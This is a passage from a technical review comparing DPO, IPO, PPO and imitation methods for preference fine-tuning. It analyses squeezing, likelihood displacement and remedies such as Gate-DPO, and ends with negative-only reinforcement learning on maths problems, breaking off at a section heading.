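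Offline IPO reached an average reward of 0.82 under R₁. A reference response that good would be at least 13 standard deviations above the mean, so sampling would not find one to imitate at any practical N. IPO can exceed the rewards in its data because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Training on pairs can therefore raise the probability of good tokens wherever they appear, and the model can combine tokens that never occurred together in the data. This is an advantage of learning from contrasts, but it doesn't require the method to favour some good responses over others.

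On-policy RWR, which has no negative gradient, reached 0.88. In this problem, repeated rounds of imitation on fresh samples therefore did better than offline training that pushes down bad responses.

### The length tasks

The next experiments used language models, with response pairs labelled by length. In Min Length, the shorter response in each pair is the chosen one, so the best possible response is empty. In Mode Length, the chosen response is the one closer to 203, the average length in the dataset. The reference policy already writes responses of about this length, so Mode Length plays the same role as R₂.

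Skew Length keeps the preference for short answers but changes the data. The researchers cut each response with 95% probability to a length drawn from an exponential distribution, which makes most responses short. The other 5% come from the ordinary supervised model. The preference data therefore covers short answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

DPO produced much shorter answers than Pref-FT and offline RWR in Min Length and Skew Length. In Mode Length, the three methods performed similarly.

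Imitating the chosen responses also limits how short answers can get in Min Length. If lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 203 and a standard deviation of 50, the shorter of two responses averages 175, so a model that imitates the chosen responses perfectly writes answers of about 175. DPO reached a length of 1. Because the labels in this task are never wrong, its loss keeps falling as the gap between shorter and longer answers widens, even at lengths far below those in the data.

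The ceiling is less restrictive in Skew Length, where the chosen responses are already short. If the researchers truncated each response independently, only 0.25% of pairs contain two ordinary answers. But a model that imitated the chosen responses would still copy their average length, while the optimal length is zero.

### Combining the push-down with fresh samples

On-policy sampling and negative gradients can be used together. For on-policy DPO and IPO, Tajwar and colleagues sampled several responses from the current policy and ranked them by reward to make new preference pairs. In the length tasks, they ranked the responses with a reward model trained on the original pairs. The table gives the final results, with the reported variation in brackets, and the hours each run took to converge. Higher results are better for the bandit, and lower results are better for length.

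| Method | Bandit reward, R₁ | Hours | Min Length | Hours | Skew Length | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.7 | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.3 | 11.8 (14.0) | 0.12 |
| PPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 0.93 | 20.5 (25.4) | 4.84 | 15.8 (11.1) | 7.26 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.12 | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.5 | 15.8 (9.3) | 15.5 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 (0.01) | 0.12 | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.4 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.4 |

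The on-policy contrastive method has the best or joint-best result on every task. It trains on fresh samples and pushes down bad responses, and the researchers describe the two as complementary. Sampling supplies responses like those the policy now produces, and the contrastive loss gives a stronger learning signal from each batch.

Fresh samples helped more in some tasks than in others. In Min Length, offline DPO already reached 1.0, so fresh samples saved time but did not shorten the answers further. In Skew Length, they reduced the average from 11.8 to 0.0, but the offline result varied widely. In the bandit, they raised IPO's reward from 0.82 to 0.92, the same as PPO, which also combines sampling with a negative gradient.

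The ranking of methods with only one of the two ingredients also changes between experiments. On-policy RWR beats offline IPO in the bandit but does much worse than offline DPO in Min Length. In Skew Length, the differences between offline DPO, PPO and on-policy RWR are small compared with their variation. Tajwar and colleagues warn that on-policy DPO will not always beat PPO.

They also varied how old the samples were by collecting 64 to 256 responses at once and updating on mini-batches of 64. With larger collections, later updates used samples from an older policy. In Min Length and Skew Length, PPO learned faster and produced shorter answers with smaller collections. In Mode Length, collection size made little difference. Best-of-N showed a similar pattern in the bandit experiments, where older samples did more harm under R₁ than under R₂.

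Reusing a batch was less harmful. In Min Length, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, and best-of-N did better with two updates than with one. But in Skew Length, eight updates made PPO unstable. Heavier reuse hurt best-of-N, which the researchers attribute to the likelihood loss keeping the policy close to the older policy that produced the samples.

### AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback

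The general preference experiments are closer to ordinary practice. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for methods that learn from human feedback, the reference policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, which wrote two responses to each prompt. A "gold" reward model labelled the pairs in place of human judges. On UltraFeedback, the reference policy was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on GPT-3.5 responses, and other models wrote the response pairs. UltraRM, a reward model built on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, scored the trained policies.

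On both datasets, DPO improved on the reference policy's average gold reward by much more than Pref-FT did. For AlpacaFarm, Tajwar and colleagues also found that fresher samples raised the gold reward of on-policy RWR and REINFORCE. They note a similar order in the benchmark's earlier results, where offline DPO and PPO did best, while Binary FeedME and another method that conditions imitation on the reward did not beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

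The ceiling applies more strongly to AlpacaFarm than to UltraFeedback. If rewards for a prompt are normally distributed, the better of two responses from the reference policy is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Pref-FT with perfect labels can therefore gain at most about that much, while DPO has no such limit. DPO's lead on UltraFeedback is harder to explain by the ceiling alone, because Pref-FT could copy text from stronger models there.

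### Length bias and tuning

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, which Tajwar and colleagues cite as a reason to expect the reward to peak away from the reference policy's peak. This bias also makes the gold reward harder to interpret, because a method can raise its score by producing longer answers. The AlpacaFarm experiment is especially vulnerable because the same gold reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study the effect of reward-model quality.

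The same preference could affect DPO more than imitation. Pref-FT copies the chosen responses and roughly matches their length. In Min Length, DPO learned a preference for short answers and produced answers far shorter than those in the training data. A preference for long answers might similarly make its answers much longer. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) attributes part of the problem to DPO's loss. The implied reward adds up one term per token, so a longer response contributes more terms. The proposed correction randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains.

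Comparing DPO and Pref-FT at matched answer lengths, or with a judge that corrects for length, would show how much of the gap this bias explains. The bias cannot explain the bandit result, because every response there has ten tokens and the reward is known exactly.

Tuning also favoured DPO slightly. The published search covers 20 combinations for DPO (five learning rates and four values of β) but only four learning rates for Pref-FT, the highest of which was half DPO's highest. If all settings were equally good and results differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 20 runs would beat the best of four by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. That could account for a small lead, but probably not for the difference in Min Length. Pref-FT's lower maximum learning rate could matter more if Pref-FT was still improving at the top of its range.

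### One peak or two?

Each of these rewards has a single peak, which is token 70 or token 20 in the bandit and the empty response in Min Length. In Mode Length, many different texts have the best length, but the score does not distinguish between them or measure how varied they are. General preference data may well contain several good kinds of answer, but the average gold reward does not show how many of these the model still gives. These experiments therefore measure how far and how fast a policy moves towards high reward, but they cannot show whether it concentrates on some good responses and neglects others.

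A small change to the bandit would test whether DPO's path is mode-seeking. Suppose responses are one token long and the reward has equal peaks at tokens 40 and 70. Token 40 is about 3.3 times as likely as token 70 under the reference policy, and the optimal policy keeps that ratio because the rewards are equal. A researcher could train one policy with DPO and another with a forward KL to the optimal policy, then compare their ratios when the peaks together hold half the probability. Comparing them at that point would remove differences in training speed and avoid the ceiling on filtered data. A much higher ratio under DPO would be evidence that its path is mode-seeking.

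The running example, with one poor response, A, and two good ones, B and C, suggests what to expect when every response has its own score. All methods start with B four times as likely as C. The next table follows small updates until A's probability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.45. The rewards for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1, β is 0.2, and a good response always beats A in DPO's labels. No paper reports these figures.

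| Training loss | Ratio of B to C when A is at 0.45 |
|---|---|
| Forward KL to the optimal policy | 8.4 |
| Offline DPO | 9.1 |
| Reverse KL to the optimal policy | 10.1 |

All three temporarily favour the more common good response, and DPO does so only slightly more than the forward KL. Pref-FT does not appear because it stops when A is still at 0.81. Earlier, when A is at 0.85, the ratio is about 4.7 under both DPO and Pref-FT. In this model, pushing down bad responses barely affects the choice between B and C. A network with shared parameters may behave differently, because changing one response's probability also affects similar responses.

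*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related test with several equally good outcomes. An agent moves through an n-dimensional grid with 2ⁿ symmetric high-reward regions. The ideal distribution gives each end point a probability proportional to its reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each sample relative to others in its group, and FlowRL each put most of their probability on one region. A version of GRPO that scales rewards by inverse probability recovered all the regions.

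This shows that reinforcement learning can lose good outcomes even when their rewards are identical. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the negative gradient, because it includes neither offline DPO nor imitation. The ideal distribution also differs from π*, since it depends only on the reward and not on the starting policy.

Experiments should also test cases where the solutions earn unequal rewards. In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026), which used mixtures of two-dimensional Gaussians and control tasks, standard reinforcement learning gradually removed alternative solutions as the rewards became less balanced between them. Adding a regulariser preserved both solutions in the Lift task, but only some of the solutions in the harder Avoid task. However, when rewards differ, the optimal policy may favour one solution, so a test must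 compare the trained policy with that optimum before attributing the lost solutions to the training method.

### Later comparisons of DPO and imitation

Imitation can do as well as contrastive training when its data is good enough. Tajwar and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that compared the two approaches on text written by language models. The methods performed similarly when the AI judge preferred responses that were already common in the data. This agrees with the results for Mode Length and one-token responses.

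Some comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with DPO test something different from Pref-FT against DPO. *Balancing the Budget* (2025), for example, uses a dataset of good responses for supervised fine-tuning and a separate dataset of preference pairs for DPO. This helps a developer decide which kind of data to collect, but the two methods then differ in their training data as well as in whether they push down bad responses.

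*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compares supervised training alone, DPO alone and supervised training followed by DPO. For text generation, each preference pair consists of a reference continuation and one written by the model. But the paper's stated DPO loss leaves out the reference policy, so this comparison also doesn't isolate what pushing down bad responses adds to imitation.

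Separating the two terms in DPO's gradient gives more direct evidence. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback and collected the final model's answers to held-out prompts. They then calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether pushing up chosen responses or pushing down rejected ones moved the model towards those answers.

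On prompts from the same dataset, the push-up accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the push-down had no clear effect in that direction. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, the push-up at first moved the model towards its final answers and the push-down moved it away, but later these effects reversed. A similar late change appeared with Qwen3-1.7B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the push-down may help DPO generalise to prompts unlike those in its training data.

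This complicates the explanation of DPO's lead on UltraFeedback, but it doesn't show that imitation would have done equally well. The final answers DPO reached may not be the best possible ones. Pushing down bad responses can also change the model's path early in training, and so affect where pushing up good ones leads later. Measuring the full effect of the push-down on quality requires a separate run without it.

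Data quality may matter more than pushing down bad responses in some settings. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO's performance, while the quality of the rejected ones often matters less. If so, a developer could gain more by replacing mediocre chosen responses with excellent ones than by searching for better rejected ones. The same replacement would also raise the best performance that imitation can reach.

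However, adding a lot of imitation to DPO does not necessarily help. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) adds the log-likelihood loss for chosen responses to DPO and tries five weights from 0.01 to 0.5. At 0.5, the two losses start out about equal. The best weight on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, was 0.03, at which the imitation loss starts at about 6% of the DPO loss. This suggests imitation worked best there as a small correction, although the size of a loss does not determine the size of its gradient.

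The push-down on rejected responses can also be too strong. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue that rejected responses dominate DPO's loss, which makes DPO worse at promoting the chosen ones. They limit the influence of rejected responses and report better results than existing methods. *RIFT* (2026) starts from imitation instead, but keeps the failed samples that filtering would discard and gives them reduced or negative weights according to their reward. Both methods use bad responses while controlling how strongly they are pushed down.

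*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example with three responses in which DPO lowers the expected reward, even with unlimited preference data that follows the Bradley-Terry model. Optimising an accurately trained reward model would have raised it. The result depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data, and DPO raises the expected reward if the pair of responses 1 and 2 is much more common than the others. The example relies on a policy that cannot represent every distribution, whereas the free-score model behind Theorem 6.5 can.

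Imitation has a simpler advantage when the chosen response is the only correct answer. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) considers three possible responses and a dataset with one pair, in which response 1 beats response 2. Imitation's loss is at its minimum only when response 1 has all the probability. DPO's loss is also at its minimum when response 1 has a probability of 0.2, response 2 has 0, and response 3, which isn't in the dataset, has 0.8. This is useful if response 3 is a better program, but DPO's loss is just as low if response 3 is faulty.

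## Where does the probability taken from a rejected response go?

DPO's loss can fall even when most of the probability taken from a rejected response moves to responses outside the training data. Tajwar and colleagues claim that this probability goes mainly to the most likely response, but they do not prove it. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) prove a version of this claim, which they call the squeezing effect, for training that only pushes a response down.

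### How a softmax redistributes probability

Suppose every response has its own logit, and write p_j for the current probability of response j. Pushing down response y means moving the logits against the gradient of log p_y. With step size η, this gives

change in the logit of y = −η (1 − p_y)

change in the logit of any other response j = +η p_j

The step lowers the logit of the rejected response y and raises the logits of all the other responses, with larger increases for more likely responses. Whatever the step size, y loses probability because its logit is the only one that falls, and the most likely of the other responses gains probability because no other logit rises more.

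Ren and Sutherland prove both results for a classifier in which training changes only the final layer. Its logits follow the same rule, but with η multiplied by the squared length of the input's feature vector, so a longer feature vector strengthens the effect.

How the remaining responses change depends on the starting probabilities. In the next table, four responses start with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. Each row shows the result of pushing down one of them with a step size of 1, calculated from the rule above.

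| Response pushed down | First (0.60) | Second (0.30) | Third (0.09) | Fourth (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| Third | 0.708 | 0.262 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| Second | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| First | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the fourth response makes only the first more likely, while the second and third also become less likely. Pushing down the first response makes all the others more likely.

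For small steps, there is a simple condition for which responses gain. Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also the chance that two independent samples from the model are identical. When training pushes down y, another response i gains if

p_i > S − p_y

and loses if p_i is smaller. In the example S is 0.458. Pushing down the fourth response puts the threshold at 0.448, which only the first response exceeds. Pushing down the first puts it below zero, so every other response gains.

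The condition also explains the trends that Ren and Sutherland describe. If all responses are equally likely, S equals p_y and the others share the freed probability evenly. If one response has a probability of 0.9, S is at least 0.81, so pushing down a very unlikely response can raise only that response with probability 0.9. The less likely the rejected response is, the higher the threshold, so more of the other responses lose probability.

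In the table, the first response, the favourite, gains less when the rejected response is less likely, whereas Ren and Sutherland say it gains more. It gains 0.209 when training pushes down the second response, 0.108 for the third and 0.083 for the fourth. The rejected response supplies 91% of the favourite's gain when it is the second response, but only 9% when it is the fourth. The rest comes from responses outside the training pair.

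Ren and Sutherland tested this with 50 classes by pushing down one that had a probability of about 0.00001. The probability of the most likely class rose sharply and all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely. Because the rejected class had almost no probability to lose, nearly all of the increase came from the other classes.

Repeating the update concentrates the probability further. Pushing down the fourth response in the example five times gives the first a probability of about 0.97. DPO's weight on each pair shrinks, but this limits the concentration only slowly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to this weak limit when the rejected response is already an "easy negative".

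### The favourite need not be a good response

Tajwar and colleagues describe where the freed probability goes in two ways. In their introduction, they say that mode-seeking methods concentrate probability on a subset of the high-reward responses. Next to Lemma 6.2, they write that it goes to the "mode", which they define as the most likely categories under the current policy. The softmax rule supports only the second description, because reward affects which response is pushed down but not which of the others gains probability.

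The two descriptions agree when the model's most probable response is already good. In the running example, the most probable response, A, is poor. If an annotator prefers B to C, one step of size 1 that only pushes down C raises A from 0.90 to 0.96 and cuts B, the preferred response, by more than half, from 0.08 to 0.038. If A is the rejected response, a step of the same size lowers A to 0.88 and raises both B and C.

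Pushing down a poor response is therefore most useful when the model gives that response often. This fits the bandit experiment with the rare reward peak, where the tokens the reference policy made most likely earned almost nothing. Moving probability towards the current mode would have kept the reward low there, so the squeezing effect cannot explain why methods with a negative gradient did well.

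Squeezing also differs from textbook mode-seeking because it moves probability toward a mode of the current model rather than a mode of the target distribution. At the start of training, the current model is π_ref.

### What the push-up on the chosen response changes

DPO also raises the chosen response, which removes the squeezing if every response has its own logit. Raising the chosen response lowers every other response's logit in proportion to that response's probability, while pushing down the rejected response raises those logits by the same amounts. These effects cancel, so the chosen response's logit rises by η and the rejected one's falls by η. If the third response in the example is chosen and the fourth is rejected, a step of size 1 gives probabilities of (0.522, 0.261, 0.213, 0.003). The third response's probability more than doubles, and the first and second responses' probabilities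 shrink by the same factor. This is why, in the free-score model, offline DPO favours B over C only slightly more than a forward KL does.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but point out that it happens only when both pushes occur in the same context. A language model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, so the chosen and rejected responses share a context only until they first differ. After that, the model predicts the rejected response's tokens from contexts that the chosen response never reaches, and there is no push-up in those contexts to offset the push-down. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, the push-down can then also change its predictions elsewhere.

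To see whether this happens in practice, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During training they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other prompts and random strings of words. Under DPO, almost all of these log-probabilities eventually fell. Those of rephrased rejected responses fell faster than those of rephrased chosen ones, although neither set was in the training data, so pushing chosen responses up and rejected ones down did affect similar text.

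The probability taken from rejected responses went to the model's most likely next tokens. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. They suggest that this concentration of probability explains why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

The measurement shows that the next-token distributions became more peaked, as expected from squeezing. It does not show that the tokens that were most likely before training gained probability, because the most likely token at a position can change during training. The most likely tokens also do not together form a response that the model would write, since each one is predicted from the preceding text of the chosen response, not from the previous most likely token.

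Longer supervised training before DPO made the fall during DPO faster. This also fits the account, because training longer on chosen responses makes the model more peaked and the rejected responses less likely.

### When the chosen response loses probability

Tajwar and colleagues measured changes in log-probability relative to the reference policy on pairs held out from training, and they report similar curves with one important exception.

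| Data and model | Method | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | DPO | fell | fell |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia-1.4B | Pref-FT | rose | rose |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | DPO | rose | fell |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | Pref-FT | rose | rose |

DPO produced the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses on both datasets. In the bandit, when there were few prompts, IPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With more prompts, the probability of the chosen responses began to fall too, and the lost probability went to responses outside the data.

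The chosen response's probability can fall even when training succeeds. If both responses in each pair are sampled from π_ref, the average change in log-probability over all of them is −KL(π_ref || π), which is never positive, so any policy that moves away from the reference lowers this average. In the running example with Bradley-Terry labels, A is the chosen response in 86% of pairs, because most pairs contain nothing better. At the optimal policy, the average log-probability is 2.05 lower than under the reference for chosen responses and 2.46 lower for rejected ones, but the expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.94. DPO showed the same pattern on AlpacaFarm, where the reference policy generated the pairs.

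By the same reasoning, Pref-FT could not have raised both averages on AlpacaFarm if the held-out responses were exact samples from π_ref. They may have come from sampling at a lower temperature, which produces high-probability responses more often. A policy can then raise both averages by becoming more peaked.

With few prompts, a model can memorise particular chosen responses and raise their probability, which may explain the bandit result. Other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses, so the limit does not apply and the probability of the chosen ones could rise further. Tajwar and colleagues give two other explanations, that the UltraFeedback responses differ more in meaning and that the Mistral model is larger.

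Their comparison changes both the model and the data, so it cannot separate these explanations. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) trained the same models on two datasets. With Pythia-410M, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 11.9 on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and by 7.3 on UltraFeedback. With LLaMA-7B, the changes were −0.06 on Anthropic-HH and +1.13 on UltraFeedback. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of dataset here, but model size alone does not explain the difference, because Qwen1.5-7B still fell by 6.2 on Anthropic-HH.

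### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the chosen responses' average log-probability falls even though the preference loss has also fallen. It calls the displacement benign when the probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones.

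Their simplest experiment rules out many of the usual explanations for why the preferred response loses probability. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model responds with a single token for agreement or disagreement. They gave each model one epoch of supervised training on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on one prompt. The preferred and rejected tokens therefore had the same context, and the model had only one pair to fit. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

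| Model | Preference | Before | After the fall | Among the tokens that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | other spellings of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

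The squeezing effect alone cannot explain these results. The preferred token was already the most likely, so pushing down an unlikely alternative should have raised its probability. With separate logits, DPO's combined update would also have raised it. Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they skipped the supervised stage and when they replaced DPO with IPO.

They trace it to the way a language model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt into a hidden vector h, each token z has its own vector W_z, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training the model to prefer token w over token l moves h along W_w − W_l. This movement changes the logit of every token z in proportion to

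W_z · (W_w − W_l)

Suppose the vectors have only one coordinate, which is 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Training on a preference for No over Never moves h by −1 − (−2) = +1, which is towards Yes. The logits of Yes, No and Never then change by +1, −1 and −2. The odds of No against Never rise by a factor of 2.7, so the loss falls, but the odds of No against Yes fall by a factor of 7.4.

Training also changes the token vectors, and this change raises No and lowers Never, just as separate logits would. Whether No gains overall depends on whether this effect is larger than the other one. The more similar the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors are, the more pushing down the rejected token also lowers the preferred one. The gradient-alignment condition in Lemma 6.2 can fail in this way.

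For responses of several tokens, the hidden vectors along each response matter too. Razin and colleagues add up these vectors to get H_w for the chosen response and H_l for the rejected one, and define a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher CHES score means that the two responses are more similar in the way that matters for displacement. The theory behind the score assumes that training can adjust each hidden vector freely, as if it were a parameter. This isn't true of real networks, so the score needs an empirical test. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Without exception, groups with higher scores showed larger falls in the log-probability of the chosen responses, while in low-scoring groups the chosen responses gained probability.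 Neither edit distance nor the similarity of the final hidden vectors predicted the falls.

Response length partly explains differences in the score. Hidden vectors for different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs therefore often have a rejected response longer than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues normalized the score for length in their next experiment, which tested whether displacement can undo safety training.

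Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe prompts, each generated two responses to every prompt in a set of such prompts. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model broke the tie. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the falls were not caused by a poor reward model.

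Here the fall in the chosen responses' probability was a failure, because most of them were refusals and the probability moved to compliant responses. A developer has to check which responses gained probability to distinguish this failure from the harmless fall in the running example.

The experiment also suggests that fresh samples have limits as a fix. A rejected response that the model has just written is usually one of its more likely responses, so pushing it down should cause less squeezing. But two samples from the same model are often alike, and pairs of similar responses cause displacement. Squeezing and displacement both come from pushing responses down, but fixing them requires different data.

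### Remedies as tests of the explanation

If similarity causes displacement, removing pairs of similar responses should prevent it. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rates of both models. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rates fell again. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rates, which supports the same explanation.

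Adding a likelihood term for the chosen response counters displacement more directly. In the same experiment, it prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. The term offsets the downward pressure on the chosen response's probability without removing the cause.

To counter squeezing, Ren and Sutherland train on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, which should reduce the damage from pushing them down. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with Anthropic-HH, comparing it with the usual procedure. The table shows how often, on about 1,000 test prompts, each judge preferred the model trained on both responses.

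| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra training on rejected responses made the model slightly worse at first, but better after DPO. Log-probabilities of other responses also fell more slowly, and the most likely next tokens ended up less dominant, as the squeezing account predicts. The size of the benefit is less certain because the judges disagree. With a standard error of about 1.6 points, Claude's preference after two epochs could be chance. The new procedure also uses twice as many supervised examples. A control with the same number of extra updates on chosen responses would show whether training on the rejected ones caused the improvement.

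Mouiche and Bahi instead reduce the push-down once a rejected response has become very unlikely. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate between 0 and 1:

g = σ( α (s − τ) )

Here s measures how likely the rejected response currently is, τ is a threshold, and α sets how sharply the gate closes. In one version, s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, and in the other it is their 10th percentile. Training treats g as a constant when computing the gradient, so it cannot lower the loss by changing g.

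The comparison used Pythia-410M and the Anthropic-HH dataset. The figures are changes in log-probability from the supervised model, except in the second column, which gives the change in the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Training on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
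| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Training on both the chosen and rejected responses first reduced the drop in probability for unrelated responses by about a quarter, but did not reduce it for the chosen ones. This would make sense if squeezing caused much of the drop for unrelated responses, while the chosen ones became less likely because they were similar to the rejected ones. The experiment did not measure similarity, however.

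Gating helped both, but IPO is a better baseline than DPO because it reached the same gap as the geometric-mean version. IPO stops at a fixed gap and ignores how unlikely a rejected response is, yet it reduced DPO's damage to the chosen responses from −11.90 to −0.95. Much of that damage seems to come from how far DPO widens the gap. Gating accounts for the remaining improvement of about two log units, and for a larger improvement among unrelated responses.

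Even that improvement comes only partly from a weaker push-down. The gate also shrinks the rejected response's contribution to the gap, so the loss takes longer to level off and the push-up on the chosen response stays strong for longer. At the settings used, the 10th-percentile gate never falls below 0.44, so it always leaves a substantial push-down in place. It still raised the chosen responses slightly more than the other version, whose gate can close almost completely. A test of squeezing alone would weaken the push-down while holding the weight on the chosen response fixed.

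Gate-DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The evidence that it also improves the text is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the comparisons shared the same 30 prompts, so they are not independent. If each prompt counts once, the standard error of each win rate is about nine percentage points.

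## Does the pattern hold when a model learns from its own samples?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems seems to reverse the pattern. When a model trains on its own responses, lowering the probability of wrong ones can keep its outputs varied, while raising the probability of right ones can narrow them. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* by splitting the usual training signal, in which a program checks each final answer and gives a reward of +1 or −1. Positive-only training uses only the model's correct responses, and negative-only training uses only the incorrect ones.

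### Right answers only, wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition questions. Each model wrote eight responses to each problem. The researchers then measured pass@k, the share of test problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is high only if the model has some chance of solving nearly every problem. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% at every k, while a model with a 10% chance on every problem scores 10% at k = 1 and 81% at k = 16.

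The table shows pass@k in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of questions from American mathematics competitions.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
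| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

Positive-only and negative-only training raised pass@1 by similar amounts, but positive-only training lowered pass@256. On MATH, it was already behind the untrained model at k = 4, with 81.6% against 83.7%. The MATH test set has 5,000 problems, so the 5.7-point loss at k = 256 is far too large to be chance. The evidence from AIME 2025 and AMC23 is weaker because they have only 30 and 40 problems, and the two methods differ by three problems on each at k = 256.

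Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, followed the same pattern. It fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to its starting level under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

Qwen3-4B can reason at length in a "thinking" mode, which the researchers switched off. Negative-only training raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, both close to the 94.5% it reaches with thinking on. Positive-only training did not improve the model, and it lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

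The narrowing under positive-only training is consistent with Tajwar and colleagues' account. They treat fresh sampling as a separate source of concentration, and repeated filtering can concentrate a model without pushing any responses down. The negative-only result is harder to reconcile with their account, because that method combines fresh samples with a negative gradient and should concentrate the model most. However, their claim is about how quickly probability moves towards high reward during training, while entropy and pass@k describe the variety of the trained model's outputs, though pass@k does so only indirectly.

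### The token-level explanation

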